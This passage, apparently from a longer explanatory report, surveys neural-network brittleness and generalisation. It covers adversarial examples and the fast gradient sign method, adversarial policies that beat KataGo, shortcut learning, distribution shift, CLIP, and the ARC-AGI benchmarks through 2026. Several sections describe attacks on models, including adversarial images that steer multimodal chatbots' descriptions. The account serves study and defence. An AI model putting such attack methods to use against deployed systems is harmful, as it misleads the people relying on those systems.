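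Random noise does far less harm than targeted changes. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but 0% after targeted changes about one sixteenth as large. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks they were not designed for. Those built to fool one small network fooled a slightly smaller one 20% of the time, whereas random noise about one and a half times as strong never did. Some also fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An attacker may therefore not need access to the network under attack.

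Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose the score for a label is a weighted sum of the n numbers in the picture:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change each number by at most ε. The best attack raises xᵢ by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, so that every term goes up. The total rise is

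Δs = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has n = 150,528. With ε = 0.007 and, say, m = 0.01, each term rises by only 0.00007, but the score rises by about 10.5. Under the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, that multiplies the label's odds by more than 30,000. If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel. For weights of equal size the typical change in the score is then ε × m × √n, or about 0.03, nearly 400 times smaller.

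A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but back-propagation can estimate how its loss responds to each pixel, just as it does for each parameter. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; θ), y))

∇ₓ is the list of slopes, one per pixel value. In the best-known example, ε was 0.007. The network labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

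The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum near any picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured this and found instead that the network's response bent more along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The arithmetic still shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain why trained networks are so sensitive to them.

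### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced much of the sensitivity to the training data. They define a feature as any number one can compute from a picture, such as how furry it looks. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to each picture:

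E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the right label. If a faint pattern of pixels predicts "cat", the network will use it, even though people can't see the pattern and a small change to the image can reverse it.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as another category, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures.

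A stricter version gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, labelling all dogs as cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible content would then get real dogs wrong. The trained network still scored 43.7% on ordinary pictures, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about them. This also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks, because separate networks trained on similar pictures find the same fragile patterns.

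Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built some that exploit no such pattern, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. Where the account does hold, the network has learned regularities that exist in its training data but that people don't use. Changing those regularities doesn't mislead people, so the network's errors still count as brittleness, but there is no reason to expect this brittleness to shrink just because networks become more accurate.

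### What it costs to defend a network

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. At each step, the developer attacks the current network and then trains it on the altered pictures with their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)

where no pixel value may change by more than ε. The inner attack is expensive. If it takes ten rounds of back-propagation, each training step costs roughly eleven times as much as usual. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments on digits, this kind of training cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and errors on normal digits also fell slightly.

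The defence lowers accuracy on photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each collection. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Collection | Largest change per pixel value | Defended network, normal pictures | Defended network, attacked pictures | Best ordinary network, normal pictures |
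|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Ordinary networks score close to zero under these attacks, so the defence helps a great deal. The last column makes the loss of accuracy on normal pictures look larger than it is, because some of the best ordinary networks learned from far more data. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, defended networks scored on average 7.6 points lower on normal pictures from CIFAR-10, 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better ones by now.

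Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%. Some attacks change a picture so much that its old label no longer fits, so 100% is not the right target. After a decade of work, the best defended network is still roughly 15 points less accurate than people on attacked versions of these small, easy pictures.

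Chatbots that accept images have the same weakness, even though they are far more capable than the digit readers of 2013. In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues used freely available image models to design altered pictures, then gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, whose weights they could not see. In more than 90% of cases, by their measure, the model's description matched the target they had chosen. These three models are no longer the leading ones.

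### A Go program that loses to weak players

Attacks can also be visible. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group by occupying every free point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before a move.

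In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could feed positions to KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early when KataGo was playing without search. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, the program found a better strategy, which was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring.

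Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo used ten million visits per move. But amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it plays badly apart from this trick. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

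This is a very clear case of brittleness. A novice can avoid the danger once someone explains it, but a program far stronger than any person repeatedly fails to avoid it. Neither too little ability nor too little thinking time obviously explains the failure.

The weakness was hard to fix. From December 2022 KataGo's developer included ring positions in its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the improved versions. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, one of them beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The developer added that attack to the training too, but another attacker, using a larger and longer ring, still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. A further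 attacker exploited an unrelated flaw: KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, training the defender against each new attacker in turn. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096. The defence made attacks harder, especially against deep search, but did not rule them out. Defending against any one fixed attack was easy, but what the defender learned hardly carried over to rings of a slightly different shape, which people find no harder to handle.

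KataGo's network was convolutional, so it might have been evaluating groups by small local patterns that fail on a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program around a transformer. It lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. They suspect the vulnerability comes from training only through self-play, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

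KataGo's ordinary play doesn't reveal this weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently even with that handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). By September 2026 the KataGo project was training transformer networks of its own. They may be stronger, but the experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to think that the new design will remove the weakness.

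### Cues that work only in the training data

Even without an attack, a network can rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed that texture can be one in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When the answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

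In ImageNet, small patches of fur or skin are usually enough to identify an object, so training does little to make the network learn whole outlines. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. Trained on these pictures, the same network chose the shape 81% of the time. The original preference for texture therefore came from the training data rather than from a limit on what a convolutional network can represent.

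Later models are less biased towards texture, but to varying degrees. A very large transformer that Google described in 2023 reached 87% on the same measure. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) tested language models that accept images, and moved one model's rate of choosing shape between 49% and 72% only by rewording the request. A person who can see both the cat and the elephant skin can also name either one on request, so which one a model mentions first matters less than it did in 2019.

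Shortcuts are more dangerous when nobody knows about them. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients, so an X-ray's source was a strong clue to whether the patient had pneumonia. A network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

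The researchers scored each network by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every other patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the first test. Most of the network's apparent skill could therefore have come from recognising the hospital, though its score in Indiana shows that it had also learned something about pneumonia.

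### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A held-out test can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well on the held-out examples. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google (2020) called the underlying problem underspecification. Many different settings of a network's parameters fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and which one training finds depends on chance. The copying experiment had the same problem, because two rules fitted every even number.

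Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet pictures, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The copies' scores on the normal test typically varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but on coarsely pixelated pictures the spread was more than ten times as large. Similarly, networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina gave similar results on pictures from familiar kinds of camera, but their results differed much more on a kind that was missing from their training. A hospital that chose among these networks by test score would in effect be choosing at random. The remedy is to test the networks under the conditions in which they will be used, but this requires anticipating those conditions.

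Even a small change to a video game can make a trained program fail. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Ken Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained a reinforcement learning program called A3C to play it well, then raised the paddle by a few pixels. A3C's average score fell nearly to zero. Their own system, Schema Networks, which learned explicit rules of cause and effect between objects, kept playing well. It had the advantage of being given a list of the objects on the screen, but a version of A3C given the same information still scored far lower.

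Marcus used this result as evidence that such programs never understand what a paddle is. It does show that A3C had not learned a rule that covered other heights, but the height had been the same in every training game, so nothing in training favoured such a rule. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) later built 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Programs trained on a few levels did badly on new ones. The gap between their performance on training levels and new levels closed as the number of training levels grew, in some games only after about 10,000. Varied training therefore works, but programs need much more of it than people do, since somebody who has learned Breakout can play with a higher paddle without further practice.

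Multimodal models, which take in both text and pictures, have a newer kind of shortcut in which they may answer from prior knowledge instead of from the picture. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (An Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three or an animal with an extra leg. It asked five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the stripes or legs. The models were right about 17% of the time, mostly because they gave the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the familiar setting was part of the cue. The errors didn't come from difficulty in counting to five, and people asked to count would very likely do much better.

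### New photographs of the same kinds of thing

Adversarial pictures and five-legged animals are rare. Ordinary distribution shift, in which new data differ from the old without anyone intending it, is a more practical worry. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) made ImageNetV2 by following the original ImageNet procedure to collect 10,000 new photographs. Every network they tested scored lower on the new set. Part of the drop came from the old scoring rule, and Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced much of it to a subtle bias in how Recht's team had selected the pictures. They estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

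More importantly, the networks ranked in almost the same order on both tests. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas newer networks should have gained less on the new pictures if researchers had merely been tuning them to the old ones.

ObjectNet is much harder. Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) had people photograph household objects at home in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side, from odd angles and against unexpected backgrounds. Networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of this drop again came from the test itself, because the photographs often show other objects too. When Ali Borji (2020) cropped them to the intended object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30%, though a substantial drop remained.

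Since more accurate networks do better almost everywhere, a raw score on new data can't show whether a network is unusually robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* offers a way round this, using 204 networks. Plotting accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the old puts most networks close to a straight line, once each accuracy p is rescaled as ln(p/(1 − p)) to stretch out the ends of the scale. The line gives the accuracy β(a) that one would expect on the new data from a network with accuracy a on the old. Effective robustness is the height above the line:

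effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on old data)

Nearly all the networks had an effective robustness of about zero. Methods that protected them from artificial blur and noise, or from adversarial changes, helped little on new photographs. The exceptions were mostly networks trained on much larger datasets, and even those did not improve on every kind of shift.

### CLIP and the dispute over its training data

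In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP scored far above the line. Alec Radford and colleagues, who described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the phrase, such as "a photo of a banana", whose list is closest to the picture's, so it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same accuracy on ImageNet itself.

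| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The two models tie on ImageNet, so the difference in each of the other rows is roughly CLIP's effective robustness, about 40 points on ObjectNet and 51 on the renditions. The last row overstates CLIP's advantage because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet closely related to the other model had got wrong. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet with labelled examples, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. This gain evidently came from cues specific to ImageNet.

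CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate their effects. They varied the amount of data, the use of language and how the network was prompted for a label, and concluded that the greater variety of training pictures accounted for nearly all the gain. But a collection of 400 million internet pictures contains many sketches, paintings and toys. A sketch was therefore probably out-of-distribution for ResNet-101 but familiar to CLIP, so comparing the two networks provides little evidence about extrapolation.

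Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this objection twice, with different results. In 2023 they took a similar collection, removed all the pictures that closely resembled those in the shifted tests, and retrained CLIP on the rest. It lost accuracy on some tests but remained well ahead of conventional networks, so near-copies of the test pictures were not the main reason for its success. But the collection still contained plenty of other sketches. For their 2024 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, they removed whole styles and trained one version of CLIP on natural photographs alone. This version did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and they concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalising to new styles.

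The second experiment better tests extrapolation in the critics' sense, and its result supports them. A CLIP model trained without drawings handles them poorly, whereas people can often recognise an object the first time they see a line drawing of it. The first experiment matters more to someone who wants to use the model, because fewer inputs fall outside a wider training distribution. Whether such a weakness persists then depends on how much the training data still leaves out.

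### People and recent models on unfamiliar pictures

By 2021, networks had largely closed the gap with people in recognising pictures with many everyday distortions. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers about pictures with low contrast, noise, missing colour and other changes. The best networks, trained on very large datasets, outperformed people on most of the 17 sets of pictures. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the comparison covers recognition at a glance. Even so, it counts against the view that networks always lose more accuracy than people when pictures change. The networks still made different mistakes from people, which average scores don't show.

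Multimodal models face a wider range of material, and their remaining weaknesses have less to do with blur and noise. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, warns that models with strong results on everyday photographs may do far worse on medical images, charts, or pictures with unusual lighting and viewpoints. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave 13 multimodal models the same passage either as text or as a picture of the text. When pieces of evidence conflicted, the model family and the order of the inputs affected which form a model relied on. If both versions are legible, the form is no reason to trust one more than the other.

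*Radiology's Last Exam* (2025) compared people and models on 50 difficult medical scans. Specialist radiologists diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best model in the study, 30%. A few months later, the same research group found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, above the trainees. These scores show a large gap in skill that was closing fast, but they don't measure an excess drop, because there was no matched set of easier scans on which the specialists and the models did equally well.

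## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

Blurring a photograph or raising a paddle alters a task that a network has already practised. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, called for a harder test. He argued that a test of intelligence has to measure how well a system learns tasks it has never practised, because one can learn little about a system from its skill at a familiar task.

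His reason is that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited "priors" (knowledge they build into the system), can raise performance on a fixed task as high as they like, and the score won't show how the system copes with anything else. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, so we can reasonably assume that the same person could learn many other things, but a chess program's strength may come entirely from the people who wrote it.

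Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills across a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. If two programs start with the same prior knowledge and reach the same standard at a new board game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

AI researchers have long complained that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine does something clever. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the intelligence of the researchers who created a program with that of the program itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The criticism that networks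 are inflexible depends only on this weaker claim.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle uses grids of at most 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Two to six pairs of grids each show an input and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. A typical rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure.

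Suppose the first input in such a puzzle contains a blue shape of nine cells and a red one of four, and only the blue shape remains in the output. The rules "keep the blue shape" and "keep the largest shape" both fit this pair. In the second pair, a green shape of eight cells remains and a blue one of three disappears, which rules out the first rule. The remaining shape was on the left in both pairs, so "keep the shape on the left" is still possible until a third pair shows the larger shape remaining on the right. The solver then finds the largest shape in the test input and draws an output grid containing only that shape. The next puzzle has a different rule, so knowing this one doesn't help.

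The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape can be symmetrical. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle, but computers did poorly on them for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), putting GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. Greater size alone had not been enough, and even in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest language models did poorly on these puzzles if they answered without reasoning first.

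ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules take several steps and its puzzles take people about five minutes. At launch, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, according to ARC Prize (2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 92.5% on version 2. In November GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% and 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so both tests are now saturated.

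Some of that skill may have come from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a laboratory could go much further. The laboratory would have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this until it had millions of examples. A hidden test puzzle would then probably resemble one the model had practised. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of bare integers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score.

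### Games with no stated rules or goal

The foundation designed version 3, released in March 2026, to make such preparation harder. It consists of 135 small games that the foundation's studio built. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, not even on what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts. Twenty-five games are public. The rest are hidden, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the foundation's annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

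In a game called cd82, one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and a picture appears in the top left corner. The player has to find out what the keys do by pressing them, guess that the picture is a target, and then rotate and dip the container in the right order to reproduce it. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never worked out what they were for, and it scored 0%.

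Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but it kept clicking. The assumption had worked on an easy level, much as a shortcut works on the training data. Models also repeatedly misidentified the games as Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and other familiar ones, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. These failures in May 2026 fitted the critics' view that networks apply the nearest pattern they have already learned.

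The scoring rewards economy. If the human baseline for level l is h actions and the model takes a actions to complete it, the level score is

S_l = min(1.15, h_l / a_l)²

A level that the model doesn't complete scores 0. Later levels count for more. For a game of n levels of which the model completes the first k, the game score is the smaller of these two numbers:

(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

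(1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

The overall score is the average over all games. Because of the first number, a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. In the paper's text, the maximum score for a level is 115%, but the printed formula allows 132%. This discrepancy matters only on levels where a model beats the baseline.

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model's score for that level is (10/100)², or 1%. In official runs the foundation stops a model at five times the human count, so any level it completes earns about 4% or more. In a five-level game where people need 10 actions per level, a model might complete the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then get stuck. Its level scores would be 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its game score would be (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%)/15, or about 11%.

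When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. The gap between people and models in March was therefore large, but only about half of what "100% against less than 1%" suggests.

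### From less than 1% to 100% in eight months

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which the commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called terribly low for a model that was helping to solve famous mathematical problems, but very high compared with its predecessor's 0.43%. He added that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect saturation by the end of the year, but it took eight weeks.

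The table uses ARC Prize's figures up to September. The standard-harness scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The last column shows scores when the harness includes the memory features that each model's developer provides.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
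| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra wrote down rules in a compact notation that it invented as it played, whereas Opus 4.7 had identified effects without turning them into rules. One of Astra's notes, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in sequence.

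With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected before launch that even a model able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person because it would have to explore more. Programs that try moves more or less blindly still need many more. The best language models now tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

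They are much more expensive than people, though. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so a solved game cost about $18. Astra learned from less experience than a person but cost around 20 times as much. Action counts measure how efficiently a system learns from experience, which is the kind of efficiency in Chollet's definition.

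### Which harness measures the model

The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores came from the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI described the problem in July, after investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. The standard harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

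OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One preserves the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

Astra's results suggest that the summaries matter a great deal. The provider's harness raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep.

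ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so differences in score come from the models. The harness also supplies all the information needed to win and lets the model decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage under those conditions. OpenAI argues that its models learn and work with their reasoning intact, so a test that deletes the reasoning tests them in a form that nobody uses.

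Both sides reject software written for these particular games. The foundation had asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With Duke University's harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on these games depend on perception rather than planning, but the Duke result suggests that Opus 4.6 could make sense of the grid in at least one of them once it had a suitable strategy.

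Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. He conceded that results are hard to compare when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are public. Since September the foundation has reported scores from both its standard harness and the providers' own. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads when providers use their own.

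The provider's harness is fairer for comparing the model's flexibility with people's, because people remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation never tested people who forgot their reasoning after each move, and they would surely have done worse too, so Astra's 62.7% can't count as an excess drop. It is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to run such a model in software that discards its reasoning.

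### What contest entries can do with much less

The foundation's annual contest tests how far a team can get without a giant commercial model. Entries for version 3 run offline, on one graphics processor, for at most nine hours. The results came out on 4 December 2026. On version 2, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to Faisal, and Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winner had scored 24%. On version 3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Chen scored 71.16% and a team from Nvidia scored 59.30%, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The $700,000 grand prize for version 3 requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, and nobody has won it.

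The Tufa Labs entry described by ARC Prize (2026) was already leading in June. It used Qwen 3.6, a freely available model with 27 billion parameters, which wrote short pieces of code to examine each game's grid and choose moves. The team found that the model did better when it improvised than when it used tools they had made by hand.

Much smaller systems can solve a good share of the grid puzzles. Cognizant trained a transformer with 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data alone, in about four hours on a single processor. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in version 1 and 17% in version 2. Faisal mentions a contest model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger's program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network.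 It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each.

These are impressive feats of engineering, and they show that Chollet's warning applies to his own test. Cognizant's transformer learned from grid puzzles and can solve only those. Its skill came from a suitable design and a lot of training data, so a high score on version 1 can't by itself prove general flexibility.

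Results from general-purpose models point the same way. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on version 1 and 81.7% on version 2, but only 2.55% on version 3. If the grid puzzles measured a broad ability to learn new tasks, one would expect a higher score on the games. Part of the gap may be due to the games' length, which strains a small model's memory, or to the harness, which ARC Prize doesn't specify for the version 3 score. Heavy practice on grid puzzles would also explain the gap.

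### How much flexibility the games demonstrate

The same suspicion applies to version 3, but less strongly. Developers have known the format since a preview in July 2025 and have had 25 public games to study since March. They could have generated thousands of similar games and trained on them, which the foundation counts as overfitting even when the test games stay secret. The extent of such training for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals is unknown, which is the main reason the scores don't support a firm conclusion.

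However, the models had not seen the hidden games, which the foundation designed not to resemble existing video games. The designers also compared their own games in pairs. A pair seemed too alike if one program could solve both games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. Practice on similar games would teach a model to experiment, look for a target and keep notes. The model would still have to work out the rules of each new game, and Astra did so in fewer moves than most people who finished.

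In April, before these results, Chollet told *Fast Company* that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. *ARC-AGI-3* had argued the month before that a reasoning model's abilities, unlike a person's, remain tied to the knowledge it gained in training. The scores since September are strong evidence against that view unless laboratories trained heavily on imitation games. If they did, the scores don't refute it, but the models have still learned a general method for an entire class of unfamiliar games.

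Either way, the best models can now learn a new task from a little experience in settings of this kind. Their excess drop here is zero or better, at least with their memory intact. But the settings are narrow. Every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Work outside a game often has none of these properties. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in ability but does not consider it AGI, partly for this reason.

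The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September the foundation was still working out how to evaluate open-ended innovation and whether a test could also measure how well AI systems can improve themselves.

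## Whether narrow gains add up to general and dependable ability

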